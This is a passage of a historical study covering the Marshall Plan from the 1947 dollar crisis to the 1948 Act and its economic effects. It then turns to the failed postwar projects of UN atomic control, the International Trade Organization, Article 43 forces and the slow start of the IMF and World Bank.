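France received the first money from both the Fund and the Bank in May 1947. By then American officials had concluded that Western Europe needed far more than either institution could lend. Since the end of the war the United States had supplied Europe with about $11 billion, two-thirds in loans and a third in relief goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan*. Cairncross's *Marshall Plan* notes that many in Washington felt that spring that this aid had not put recovery on a firm footing.

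### Why Europe ran out of dollars

Before the war, Britain produced only 32 per cent of its own food, and Belgium, Norway and Switzerland each produced 47 per cent. Western Europe paid for its imports mainly by exporting manufactured goods, and covered the rest with earnings from shipping, insurance, tourism and foreign investments. The war reduced all of this income, as well as supplies from nearby countries. *The European Recovery Program* (1947), a Senate Committee on Foreign Relations background study by congressional staff, points out that Germany no longer sold its neighbours much, and that Eastern Europe had less food to spare and political reasons not to trade. Western European governments turned to the Americas, where sellers wanted to be paid in dollars.

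William Clayton, the under-secretary of state for economic affairs, put Europe's dollar deficit for 1947 at $5 billion, even with living standards at a bare minimum. Two American imports cost the equivalent of more than a third of that sum:

- Coal: 30 million tons × $20 = $600 million.
- Grain: 12 million tons × $100 = $1,200 million.

Coal was already short when the exceptionally cold winter of 1946–47 set in, and a drought followed. Yet the sixteen governments that later asked for aid reported in September 1947 that industry in most of their countries had regained its autumn 1946 level by the middle of the year (the passage is reprinted in The National Archives' *Marshall Aid*). They were paying for this recovery with their gold and dollar reserves. Once these ran out, they would have to cut imports, and production would fall for lack of fuel and materials.

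Clayton also saw that trade between town and country was failing. Farmers distrusted paper money and could find few tools or clothes to buy with it, so they kept their food. France and Italy then had to import more wheat, but they lacked the dollars to pay for it.

### Two memoranda in May

George Marshall, the secretary of state, spent six weeks in Moscow in March and April 1947 but failed to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union on Germany. He came home believing that Stalin was content to watch Western Europe decline. "The patient is sinking while the doctors deliberate," he told Americans by radio on 28 April. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *The Marshall Plan in 10 Minutes* (2026) recounts that he gave George Kennan, the diplomat in charge of the State Department's new Policy Planning Staff, two weeks to propose something, though Kennan took three.

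Kennan wanted the European countries to write their own programme, which American aid would supplement for four or five years. He thought the United States should give grants and stop talking of loans where it saw no prospect of repayment. It should also be able to end the aid at once if communists sabotaged or misused it. *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Kennan)*, which he discussed with Under-Secretary Dean Acheson on 19 May, also proposed an immediate campaign called "Coal for Europe". Kennan expected its main effect to be psychological, because Europeans would see that the United States had started to act.

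Clayton wrote his memorandum, dated 27 May, on the flight home from trade talks in Geneva. In it he warned that millions of people in Europe's cities were slowly starving. He thought the United States must run the new programme and avoid another UNRRA, in which the countries receiving aid had voted on how it was used while the United States paid most of the bill. In *The Reminiscences of William Lockart Clayton*, Clayton (1962) recalled that he obtained UNRRA's last appropriation only by promising Congress that UNRRA would close on a fixed date.

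On 28 May the State Department's senior officials met to discuss the proposals. The *Summary of Discussion on Problems of Relief, Rehabilitation and Reconstruction of Europe* records that Clayton asked for $6 billion to $7 billion a year for three years. The officials disagreed over who should design the programme. Kennan feared that if Americans wrote it, Europeans would blame them for every failure. Benjamin Cohen and Willard Thorp replied that European governments had shown little ability to agree, and might agree on an unsound plan. Charles Bohlen suggested a compromise in which the Europeans would write the plan, but the United States would make clear that Congress would pay only for a joint scheme.

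They also argued about whether to use the Economic Commission for Europe, a UN body that included the Soviet Union. Clayton thought it useless because small countries would be too afraid of the Soviet Union to resist its obstruction. Dean Rusk warned that the American public might turn against another programme that bypassed the UN. Acheson took this danger seriously and saw no chance of Congress passing a law by July. He suggested spending four to six months on negotiation and public education, then going to Congress in a special autumn session or on 3 January 1948.

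No single official invented the Plan. Hoffmann and Maier, in *The Marshall Plan*, a volume from a conference of former officials and historians, treat the idea as collective, and Clayton refused to be called its father. The likely cost was public by 21 May, when the Grey River Argus (1947), a New Zealand newspaper, reported unofficial talk in Washington of $5 billion a year for five years.

### The speech and the Soviet refusal

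Marshall spoke for about ten minutes at Harvard University on 5 June. He named no sum and offered no plan. "The initiative, I think, must come from Europe," he said. The United States would help Europeans draft a plan and later support it as far as it could. He had the State Department play the speech down because he wanted Europeans to respond before American politicians began to argue about it.

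Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, welcomed the offer on 13 June and within days went to Paris to see his French counterpart, Georges Bidault. Marshall had said on 12 June that his offer covered the Soviet Union, so the two ministers invited Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, and the three began talks on 27 June.

Britain and France proposed a steering committee to survey each country's resources and draw up a joint programme. Molotov objected that such a committee would interfere in the affairs of independent states. He wanted each government to list its own needs and the United States to state in advance how much it would give. He walked out on 2 July. Poland and Czechoslovakia had both shown interest but withdrew under Soviet pressure. The Czechoslovak government did so after its prime minister and foreign minister had visited Moscow. The Soviet Union then signed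 trade agreements with several governments in Eastern Europe, which observers called the "Molotov Plan".

The officials at the May meeting had wanted terms that Eastern European countries could accept only by loosening their economic ties to Moscow, so an open offer on these terms was less risky than it looked. The sixteen governments wrote in their report that Britain and France much regretted the failure to reach agreement with Molotov, but Clayton recalled that he had always been glad of it. Molotov's departure also ended the argument over the Economic Commission for Europe, because the western countries could now set up a committee without the Soviet Union.

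### Sixteen countries and one request

Bevin and Bidault invited 22 other governments the day after their talks with Molotov collapsed. The Library of Congress dates the invitation to 19 June, which cannot be right if it followed those talks. Fourteen governments accepted, and the conference opened in Paris on 12 July. It created the Committee of European Economic Co-operation (CEEC), under the British official Oliver Franks, and set up groups on food, steel, transport and fuel after four days of sessions.

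The committee at first estimated that its members would run a deficit of about $29 billion with the dollar area between 1948 and 1951. Clayton told the delegates that the American people would never agree to their first total, which he remembered fifteen years later as between $30 billion and $40 billion. In its final report, the committee asked the United States for $19 billion and counted on another $3 billion from the World Bank and other sources.

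Clayton had more trouble over his demand that the sixteen countries form an organisation to examine one another's economies and continue working together after the aid ended. Several delegations preferred to forgo the aid, and Franks warned him that the condition might break up the conference. When one delegate told him that Europeans were not used to looking over a neighbour's back fence, Clayton answered that perhaps they had better forget the whole enterprise. The meeting adjourned on a Thursday so that three delegations could consult their governments, and all three returned with consent on the Monday.

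American officials still feared that they would receive sixteen shopping lists added together. On 12 September they put six conditions to the conference:

- steps towards stable currencies and public finances;
- a commitment by each country to its production targets;
- lower trade barriers;
- use of the World Bank for some capital needs;
- a continuing organisation;
- recognition of common objectives and shared responsibility for meeting them.

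The delegates accepted them all and presented their report on 22 September. The Europeans had the initiative, as Marshall had promised, but the United States could send back any draft it did not want to fund.

### Preparing a reluctant Congress

Republicans had won control of Congress in 1946 by promising lower taxes and less spending, and Truman faced an election in 1948. Vandenberg, now chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote that it would be "next to impossible" to keep party politics out of the matter. The administration consulted legislators early, as it had over the Charter, and this time also gave them an unusual amount of research.

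On 22 June, seventeen days after the speech, Truman appointed three committees. Interior Secretary Julius Krug led the first, which examined whether the United States had the materials to spare. The second, the Council of Economic Advisers under Edwin Nourse, studied the effect on American prices and production. Commerce Secretary Averell Harriman chaired the third, the President's Committee on Foreign Aid, whose nineteen members came from business, farming, labour and the universities. Its report, *European Recovery and American Aid* (1947), describes its task as advising on how much the country could "safely and wisely" provide. Vandenberg had suggested this committee, and its many industrialists made it harder to call the programme socialist. All three committees had reported by early November.

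Congress made its own inquiries. A House committee under Christian Herter sailed for Europe on 28 August and returned on 10 October, and some of its members visited 22 countries. By the autumn more than 214 members of Congress, about two-fifths of the total, had been to Europe.

A State Department committee had been meeting on Tuesday and Thursday evenings since June. A wider steering committee with members from ten other departments and offices first met on 9 September. Its working groups drafted the bill, calculated each country's deficit and checked whether American suppliers could provide what the Europeans wanted. According to the State Department's *The Washington conversations on European economic cooperation*, Under-Secretary Robert Lovett kept the discussions confidential because he feared their effect abroad. From October these officials questioned a delegation from the Committee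 of European Economic Co-operation (CEEC) in Washington.

France and Italy could not wait for the full programme. Truman's advisers looked for $580 million that he could spend without a new law but could not find it, so they had to ask for a special session of Congress, which opened on 17 November. Congress approved $522 million in interim aid for France, Italy and Austria, and Truman signed the measure on 17 December.

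Two days later he sent Congress the main proposal, for about $17 billion over four and a quarter years. By then a publicity campaign had been running for months. A Citizens' Committee for the Marshall Plan, with more than 300 prominent members, circulated petitions, wrote articles and lobbied Congress. In early autumn half of Americans had heard of the Plan, and many of them opposed it. By December two-thirds had heard of it and only 17 per cent were opposed.

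### The hearings, Prague and the votes

The Senate held 30 days of hearings and the House 27, and the records total 3,735 pages. Opponents called the Plan a "socialist blueprint", warned of inflation and taxes, and calculated that it would cost $129 for every person in the country. The administration responded with any argument that might win a vote: humanitarian need, export markets, European unity and the danger of communism. In testimony reproduced in the George C. Marshall Foundation's *European Recovery Program* (2014), Army Secretary Kenneth Royall added that without such a programme the Army would immediately need more men and money.

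In February 1948, after the hearings had begun but before either house had voted, communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support. Kennan's staff had half expected such a move, having written in the State Department's 1947 *Résumé of World Situation* that the halt in the communist advance in Western Europe was forcing Moscow to tighten its hold on the East. But the coup reminded many Americans of the appeasement of the 1930s.

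The George C. Marshall Foundation credits the coup with helping to overcome the last serious resistance in Congress. The coup probably sped up the vote, but it can hardly have decided it. The Senate approved the bill on 13 March by 69 to 17, so 26 senators would have had to change sides to stop it. The House approved it by 329 to 74, so 128 members would have had to do the same. Clayton remembered it as clear from the beginning that Congress would adopt the programme, though he had the benefit of hindsight. The coup may have mattered more to the terms. The administration's bill would have authorised $6.8 billion for fifteen months, or about $453 million a month. Congress shortened the commitment to twelve months but barely reduced the monthly rate, authorising $5.3 billion, or about $442 million a month.

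Sources give different dates for the House's vote of 329 to 74. The Congressional Research Service gives 31 March, while the Marshall Foundation gives 2 April, the day Congress passed the Act according to the Library of Congress. Both dates make sense if the House passed its version on 31 March and the two houses approved a common text on 2 April, so 31 March is the better date for the 329 to 74 vote. Truman signed the Act on 3 April.

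### Hoffman's agency and the OEEC

Many Republicans distrusted the State Department, so Congress created a separate Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA) to run the programme and exempted it from many of the usual government rules. Congressional leaders wanted a Republican businessman in charge, so Truman appointed Paul Hoffman, president of the car manufacturer Studebaker, who had served on Harriman's committee. Harriman went to Paris to head the agency's European office, which had a staff of 600.

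The continuing organisation that Clayton had demanded became the OEEC, which held its first official meeting on 15 April. Each year its members submitted their programmes, and it recommended how the ECA should divide the aid. They quarrelled over the shares, particularly as the total fell each year, but eventually agreed on a formula. Each country also signed an agreement with the United States, promising to stabilise its currency, raise production and supply economic information.

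Congress kept control over the money. The ECA had to return for funds three more times after the first authorisation, and a joint "watchdog" committee monitored its work.

### What happened to one shipment

Suppose a French engineering firm wanted an American machine costing $10,000. France included the purchase in its programme, and the ECA approved a grant to cover it. The firm ordered the machine through ordinary commercial channels, and the American manufacturer was paid from the grant, so France spent none of its own dollars.

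The firm still had to pay francs worth $10,000, and the French government put the same amount into an account called the counterpart fund. The grant had therefore supplied a machine that France could not otherwise have afforded to import, and left the government with francs to spend at home. Up to 5 per cent of the francs, or $500 worth, could go to the ECA's expenses in Europe and to raw materials that the United States needed. The government could spend the other $9,500 on something like a power station or a railway, but only if the ECA approved.

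A British firm would have bought the machine in the same way, but Britain used most of its counterpart money to pay off public debt, because spending it might have raised prices. As a result, Hoffman's agency had much less influence over British investment. France accounted for half of all the counterpart money spent on production, and its modernisation plan depended heavily on these funds.

Congress also protected American suppliers by requiring that American ships carry half the goods and that a quarter of the wheat arrive as flour. Recipients spent about 70 per cent of the ECA's dollars in the United States.

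### How much difference the aid made

Of the total of $13.3 billion, Britain received $3.2 billion, France $2.7 billion, Italy $1.5 billion and West Germany $1.4 billion. More than 90 per cent of the ECA's aid took the form of grants. The results by 1951 were good, though uneven:

| Measure | Target | Result by 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | 30% above 1938 | 35% above |
| Agricultural output | 15% above 1938 | 11% above |
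| Steel | 55 million tons a year | 60 million tons |
| Coal | 30 million tons above pre-war output | Slightly below 1938 |

The Congressional Research Service's longer history puts the rise in industrial output since 1947 at 55 per cent, while its short anniversary note (2017) gives 64 per cent. Neither figure measures how much of the rise would have happened without American money.

*The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984), by the economic historian Alan Milward, makes the best-known case that recovery was already under way. Milward saw the crisis of 1947 as a shortage of foreign currency caused by the recovery itself, because governments were investing heavily and importing the equipment to do so. On this view, American aid let them continue ambitious plans rather than saving them from collapse. The sixteen governments' own report supports much of this, since it describes industry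 as having regained its earlier level before any Marshall aid arrived.

Critics of the Plan add that the aid never exceeded 5 per cent of the recipients' national income. The Congressional Research Service attributes Europe's high rate of investment, about 20 per cent of income, largely to the United States, arguing that national savings were practically zero in 1948. These figures are hard to reconcile. If aid was at most 5 per cent of income, it could have paid for no more than a quarter of the investment, and Europeans must have financed the rest.

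However, comparing the aid with national income understates its importance, because Europe could not produce the dollars it needed for imports. The ECA had $6.2 billion for its first fifteen months, or about $5 billion a year. The recipients' gold and dollar deficit was a little over $8 billion in 1947 and $4.5 billion in 1949, so the aid covered most of the gap that threatened to stop their imports. Milward could accept this and still deny that Europe faced ruin, because governments might have cut investment or consumption instead. That would have been dangerous in countries where food was already short and communist parties were strong.

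J. Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen argued in 1991 that the aid was too small to explain the recovery through investment alone, and that it worked through the policy conditions attached to it. They called the Plan history's most successful structural adjustment programme, meaning one that gives aid in return for economic reform. Governments that balanced their budgets and freed prices and trade could use American goods to soften the hardship of reform.

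There is some direct evidence for De Long and Eichengreen's explanation, though it fits trade better than economic policy as a whole. The ECA threatened to stop aid to Italy because Italy had not adopted recommended programmes, and in April 1950 it withheld aid from Greece. OEEC members removed half their import quotas by the end of 1949 and three-quarters by February 1951. But the United States could not make governments give up control of their exchange rates, and it had little say in how governments ran their economies when they used counterpart money to repay debt.

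The political effects are even harder to measure. Kennan claimed that the psychological effect was "four-fifths accomplished before the first supplies arrived". Communist strength in Western Europe fell by almost a third between 1946 and 1951. But the journalist Theodore White, writing in 1953, thought the poorest workers had lost little of their communist loyalty, because the gains in production had hardly reached them.

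### One donor and no universal treaty

The 303 days between Marshall's speech and the Act divide as follows:

| Stage | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding participants | 5 June 1947 | 12 July 1947 | 25 + 12 = 37 |
| European drafting | 12 July 1947 | 22 Sept 1947 | 19 + 31 + 22 = 72 |
| American review | 22 Sept 1947 | 19 Dec 1947 | 8 + 31 + 30 + 19 = 88 |
| Congress | 19 Dec 1947 | 3 Apr 1948 | 12 + 31 + 29 + 31 + 3 = 106 |

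American review and legislation took 194 days, nearly two-thirds of the total, even though Truman's committees had started work three weeks before the Paris conference opened. Sixteen governments had agreed on a joint request for American funding in much less time.

The sixteen recipient governments had a strong reason to agree, and unlike the founders of the IMF and the UN, they were not writing permanent rules for the whole world. The money depended on a single American statute instead of a universal treaty, and any one recipient could have stayed away without stopping the others. The conference of the sixteen opened only ten days after the Soviet Union left the talks in Paris.

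Rivalry with the Soviet Union gave the administration its most effective argument in Congress, but it also shortened the programme. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States shifted its aid towards rearmament, and the Plan ended on 31 December 1951, six months early. The OEEC continued, and in 1961 it became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, with the United States and Canada as full members.

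## What the same governments failed to build, and what began late

The Paris conference on Marshall's offer opened on 12 July 1947. Three days later the Security Council held its last discussion of the armed forces that members had promised it in the Charter. On the same day Britain made sterling convertible, as its American loan required, but it had to suspend convertibility after five weeks. Acheson and Clayton, who helped prepare the Marshall Plan that May, also worked on plans for international atomic control and a world trade organisation, neither of which came into being.

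### A plan to own the uranium

The Charter contained nothing about atomic weapons because delegates signed it six weeks before the United States dropped the first atomic bomb on Japan. At a foreign ministers' meeting in Moscow in December 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes proposed what *This Day In History* calls a hazy plan for UN control, and Stalin agreed to the idea. On 24 January 1946, two weeks after it first met, the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission's members were the eleven governments on the Security Council, plus Canada.

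The United States still had no detailed proposal to give the commission. Byrnes had appointed a committee under Acheson on 7 January, and it finished on 17 March, 69 days later, according to Acheson's letter in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). David Lilienthal, who ran a large federal power company, led the committee's technical advisers. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the bomb.

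The advisers did not think inspection alone would work. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or explosive for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended, and a government could change its intentions overnight. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Governments and companies could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. If a government secretly mined uranium, the mining itself would break the agreement, so inspectors would not have to establish its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have some warning and plants of their own.

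Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch wanted to shape the policy himself, but the State Department had already published the report. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, this left him little room to change it, and he accepted most of it after several months of argument. His main change was to add penalties for violations. Acheson and Lilienthal had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that punishment for violators must be certain and that no permanent member should be able to veto it. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, he wanted a simple majority to decide.

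Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, responded five days later by proposing a different treaty. Governments would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and, within three months of the treaty taking effect, destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had.

| | Acheson and Lilienthal | Baruch | Soviet Union, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | International ownership | International ownership or control | National ownership |
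| Punishment | Not mentioned | Set penalties, with no veto | Each government punishes its own citizens |
| American bombs | Disposal in stages, at dates left open | Disposal once the Authority can stop others building bombs | Destruction within three months |

On 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives 31 December, the date on the report.) The plan still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union opposed it, so the majority could not put it into effect.

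The two governments were by then also arguing about whether to deal with atomic weapons before other weapons. On 27 December the Soviet Union had proposed a commission to prepare general cuts in armaments within three months. The American representative wanted the Council to deal with atomic control first. He argued that if governments could devise safeguards against atomic bombs, they would have little trouble applying them to lesser weapons. Australia and France thought the Council could work on both at once. According to the United Nations yearbook, on 13 February 1947 the Council voted ten to none to create a Commission for Conventional Armaments and excluded atomic weapons from its work. The Soviet Union abstained because of that exclusion.

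In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of the plants that governments declared. Most other members of the commission thought this inadequate because it would do little to find hidden plants. A year later the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports. It tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952.

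### Could the atomic plan have worked?

One explanation for the failure is that the two governments wanted incompatible things. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The plan would have put Soviet mines and plants under an international body, with foreign staff moving around a country that kept even its economic statistics secret. Gromyko attacked this in March 1947 as interference in the Soviet economy. His objection applied equally to Acheson and Lilienthal's version, so it is hard to believe that Baruch ruined a plan Moscow would otherwise have accepted.

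Baruch's critics nevertheless had a point about the veto, because the Soviet Union would have lost much more than the United States by giving it up. Geib (1974), in *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping*, notes that the United States could count on its allies and a sympathetic majority of the other members, which the political scientist John Stoessinger called a "hidden veto". The United States could also protect its interests by threatening to withdraw an offer. In the spring of 1947, when the Security Council debated the American terms for governing Pacific islands taken from Japan, the American representative said that he would not veto amendments he opposed, but warned that his government might withdraw its offer altogether. It could likewise have withdrawn its offer to give up its bombs, so it had less need of a veto.

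But the penalties would have mattered less in practice than the quarrel over them suggests, because nobody could have punished the Soviet Union for building a bomb without risking a war, whatever the voting rule. In September 1947 the commission adopted a second report, which dealt with ownership and inspection instead of punishment. The Soviet Union had abstained on the first report but voted against this one.

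The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it would have lost its lead before anyone had checked what Soviet laboratories were doing. If inspectors had gone in first, they would have learned the locations of Soviet mines and factories, which American bomber crews would have needed to know. The United States would meanwhile have kept its bombs and could have continued to judge the controls inadequate. In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union suggested that a ban and a control agreement should take effect on the same day. The majority refused because a date in a treaty could not guarantee that the inspectors would be in place by then.

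This is the most precise explanation of what neither government could concede while only one of them had the bomb. But a better timetable would have helped only if Stalin had been willing to let foreign inspectors move freely, which he never offered. Baruch's terms probably made the failure quicker and more public than it had to be.

### The Havana Charter

The International Trade Organization (ITO) failed for reasons that had little to do with the Soviet Union. American officials meant it to be the third economic institution, alongside the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They published proposals in December 1945 and a draft charter in September 1946, which delegates revised in London, New York and Geneva. More than fifty countries then met in Havana in November 1947, and 53 governments had signed the Final Act by the time the conference closed on 24 March 1948.

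Members would have promised to reduce tariffs, to give up import quotas and to treat one another's goods alike. The charter also had chapters on employment, economic development, foreign investment, cartels and agreements on raw materials. Most of the promises on trade came with exceptions:

- a country short of foreign currency could limit its imports;
- a poorer country could protect new industries, in some cases only with the organisation's approval;
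- Britain and the Commonwealth could keep their existing tariff preferences until they negotiated them away;
- a government could restrict farm imports if it was also limiting production at home, an exception that the United States itself wanted.

These clauses helped persuade governments to sign, but they lost the charter support in Congress. Almost every country except the United States was short of dollars in 1948. An American car maker could therefore expect the US tariff on British cars to fall while Britain lawfully kept restricting imports of American cars. Business groups that had long supported freer trade complained that the charter legalised the barriers they wanted to remove. They also thought the clauses on investment gave governments too much freedom to restrict or take over foreign companies.

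According to the Los Angeles Times' *Back to the Future*, liberals found the charter too weak and conservatives thought it threatened national sovereignty. The exceptions had put off the charter's natural supporters. They also failed to win over manufacturers who wanted protection, because the charter would still have lowered American tariffs.

The Fund's Articles also contained large exceptions, which Congress had accepted in 1945. Treasury speakers had generally not mentioned them, and few people had yet seen how they would work. By 1949 American exporters had dealt with dollar shortages and import controls for several years.

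Truman had taken the UN Charter to the Senate six days after its signing, but he sent the Havana Charter to Congress on 28 April 1949, 400 days after the conference ended. The Marshall Plan and the North Atlantic Treaty had come first. His message repeated an argument from the campaign for the Fund, that in the 1930s nations had acted separately and each had tried to gain at the others' expense (Truman Library, 1949).

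A House committee held hearings on the charter in the spring of 1950, but neither house voted on it. Republicans gained seats that November, and the war in Korea preoccupied the administration. Southern Democrats, who had traditionally favoured free trade, were becoming less sure of it as manufacturing spread in their states. In December the administration announced that it would not submit the charter to Congress again. Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, attributes the decision chiefly to this domestic opposition.

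Other governments had been waiting to see what the United States would do. Britain announced in February 1951 that it would not ratify. *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, found this unsurprising, since without the United States the organisation "could have no real meaning".

### The agreement that was supposed to be temporary

GATT survived because Truman could join it without a new vote in Congress, using the power to cut tariffs that Congress had already given him. In 1947, 23 governments negotiated tariff cuts at Geneva and did not want to wait for the ITO before applying them. According to the U.S. Department of State, they turned the Havana Charter's chapter on commercial policy into a separate agreement, with a Protocol of Provisional Application to bring it into force quickly. They must have worked from the earlier Geneva draft, because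 they signed GATT on 30 October, three weeks before the Havana conference opened.

Under the protocol, governments had to apply the tariff cuts in full, but they had to follow most of the other rules only where these did not conflict with their existing laws. For example, GATT allowed extra duties on subsidised imports only if the imports were harming a domestic industry. An American law allowed such duties without proof of harm, and the United States could keep using it because it was older than GATT. *From GATT to WTO*, an economic history, says the clause allowed the United States to promote freer trade or break the rules, as it found necessary.

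GATT operated on this weak legal basis for 47 years, through seven more rounds of negotiations, until the World Trade Organization replaced the provisional arrangement on 1 January 1995. The governments that drafted the ITO failed to create an organisation, but they kept the part of the plan that most of them valued, the exchange of tariff cuts.

### An army for the Security Council

In October 1944 Roosevelt promised Americans an organisation with "the power to act quickly and decisively to keep the peace by force" (quoted in Haynes and Ignatieff, *Mobilizing Public Support for the United Nations*). Article 43 of the Charter required members to supply forces to the Security Council, but only under special agreements that each government would negotiate and ratify later. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, would advise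 the Council and direct the forces. Its planners modelled it on the wartime Allied command.

The Council gave the committee its first task on 16 February 1946 and later set a deadline of 30 April 1947 for a report on general principles. The committee met the deadline, and its five delegations agreed on 25 of the report's 41 articles. National contingents would keep their own commanders and discipline but come under the Council's control when it called on them. The permanent members would supply most of the troops at first.

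The planned force was large. Hill reports in *The Military Staff Committee* that the British chiefs of staff began with 8 to 12 divisions, 1,200 aircraft and four aircraft carriers. By 1947 the five governments' proposals suggested a force of about 15 divisions, with aircraft including 750 bombers and 500 fighters.

The five permanent members disagreed over what forces each should contribute. China, France, Britain and the United States wanted "comparable" contributions, which could differ widely in their mix of land, sea and air forces. The Soviet Union wanted contributions equal in size and composition. If the five could have spared 300, 200, 100, 50 and 20 bombers, the majority's text would have allowed the Council all 670, and the countries with few bombers would have made up the difference in troops or ships. The Soviet text would have limited each country to 20, the most the weakest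 could spare, for a total of 100. The Council could have allowed exceptions, but any permanent member could have vetoed them.

The Soviet Union lacked some of the equipment that the Americans and British could provide, and it did not want their navies and air forces to dominate the UN force. For similar reasons, it proposed that contingents stay in their own countries until the Security Council called on them and go home within 30 to 90 days of finishing their work. The British, Americans and Chinese wanted to station troops anywhere they had a legal right of access, which would have included American bases abroad.

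The powers other than the Soviet Union also disagreed among themselves. France and China wanted the right to withdraw their contingents in a national emergency, and the other three refused. Britain and France wanted the Council to be able to appoint separate commanders for land, sea and air forces under a supreme commander. But the Soviet delegation had refused to accept the articles on the force's overall size unless contributions were equal, so the dispute over contributions held up the rest.

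The Security Council began discussing the report in June 1947 and provisionally adopted many of the agreed articles. It failed to settle the article on contributions and never considered the other disputed ones. The United Nations' *Article 43*, an official record of the article's use, states that the Council last discussed the report on 15 July 1947 and that nobody has negotiated or signed an agreement under the article. The committee spent another year trying to reconcile the five estimates of the force's size. Its Soviet chairman, General Vasiliev (1948), then told the Council in *Letter Dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman of the Military Staff* that the committee could not go further until the Council settled the principles.

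Most governments blamed the Soviet Union. A 1948 New Zealand government report attributed the lack of progress in three UN security bodies to disagreement between the Soviet Union and the other members. Britain proposed a General Assembly resolution deploring members that refused "to accommodate themselves to the views of the majority". But the Soviet Union had joined an organisation in which the majority could not overrule it on such matters. Geib concedes that the Soviet legal position may well have been correct on a strict reading of the Charter.

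In June 1950 North Korea invaded the South, and the Council had no forces to call on. It was able to recommend that members help South Korea only because the Soviet representative was boycotting its meetings. The troops fought under American command. In 1961 a British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress on Article 43 since 1948 (Hansard, 1961). Some forty years later, Hill found that the committee still met every fortnight but had no work to do.

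The lack of these agreements may have mattered less than it seems. Even with 15 divisions ready, the Council could not have used them against the wishes of a permanent member. The lack of agreements had more effect in smaller conflicts, where the UN had to ask governments for peacekeeping troops each time.

### Institutions that opened before they could do much

The Fund announced exchange rates for 32 members in December 1946, most of them the rates already in use. Members drew about $470 million from the Fund in 1947, less than a tenth of Europe's dollar deficit that year, which Clayton estimated at $5 billion. In April 1948 the Fund decided that countries receiving Marshall aid should ask it for dollars only in exceptional cases, and in 1950 no member drew anything.

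The Bank was short of money it could lend. Members paid in only a fifth of their subscriptions, and most of them paid largely in currencies that borrowers could not use to buy American goods. The United States' paid-in share was $635 million, a fifth of its $3,175 million subscription, and the $250 million loan to France equalled 39 per cent of that share. The Bank sold its first bonds in New York in July 1947, and by the end of August it had lent $497 million to France, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg. The Marshall Plan then took over most of the reconstruction, and the Bank began to look for projects in poorer countries, starting with Chile in 1948.

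Sterling was a harder test of the plans made at Bretton Woods. The American loan took effect on 15 July 1946, and its terms required Britain to make current earnings of sterling convertible by 15 July 1947. If a Belgian firm then sold steel to Britain for £1 million, the Belgian central bank could exchange the pounds in London for $4.03 million. Belgium needed dollars, as did almost every other country that traded with Britain, so Britain ended up using the American loan to relieve much of the world's dollar shortage.

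The government suspended convertibility on 20 August, after 36 days. Only about $400 million of the $3.75 billion loan was left, although Britain had been entitled to draw on it until the end of 1951. Convertibility caused only part of this loss of dollars. Britain was also buying far more from the United States than it sold there, and American prices had risen since the negotiators fixed the size of the loan.

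The Fund's rules would have allowed Britain to keep its controls. The loan of 1945 was close to what the American bankers had wanted instead of the Fund. The loan's failure showed that the bankers had been right to doubt whether the Fund could handle the transition from war, but their alternative worked no better. The three-year limit in Senator Ball's 1945 amendment would have expired in March 1950, when nearly every European member still had exchange restrictions.

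In September 1949 Britain devalued the pound from $4.03 to $2.80. The Fund's founders had expected it to judge such changes, but Britain put this one to the Fund's board only the day before announcing it, which left no time for a serious examination. The next year OEEC members set up the European Payments Union. Each member offset its surpluses and deficits with all the others and settled only the balance, partly in gold or dollars and partly on credit. This was a regional version of the worldwide clearing system Keynes had wanted, with much tighter limits on credit.

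The Fund first lent on a large scale in 1956, when Britain's invasion of Egypt set off a run on sterling and Britain drew $561 million. At the end of December 1958, Britain, France, West Germany and most of their neighbours let foreigners convert their earnings from current trade, and they closed the Payments Union. The Fund's founders had intended this kind of convertibility, but it came thirteen years after the Articles took effect and seventeen years after White's first outline.

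### Whose consent each scheme needed

| Scheme | Could it start without the Soviet Union? | Did it need a new vote in Congress? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | No | Yes | In force in October 1945 |
| Fund and Bank | Yes | Yes | In force in December 1945, small role at first |
| Marshall Plan | Yes | Yes | Law in April 1948 |
| GATT | Yes | No | Provisional from 1948 |
| ITO | Yes | Yes | Congress never voted |
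| Atomic control | No | Yes | Deadlock |
| Article 43 forces | No | Yes | Deadlock |

Soviet opposition did not stop the Fund, the Bank or the Marshall Plan, because the other governments could go ahead without the Soviet Union. Atomic control needed Soviet participation. An agreement that left out the country most likely to build the next bomb would have been of little use, and the United States would not have given up its own weapons under it.

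The UN Charter is the exception, since it needed Soviet consent and got it. At Yalta, Stalin secured a veto over any use of the organisation's power against his country. Baruch asked him to give up that protection where atomic weapons were concerned, and to open his territory to a body in which the Soviet Union would usually be outvoted. The negotiators of Article 43 kept the veto over the use of force, but they had to decide how strong each great power's contribution of forces would be compared with its rivals', a question the governments had been able to put off at San Francisco.

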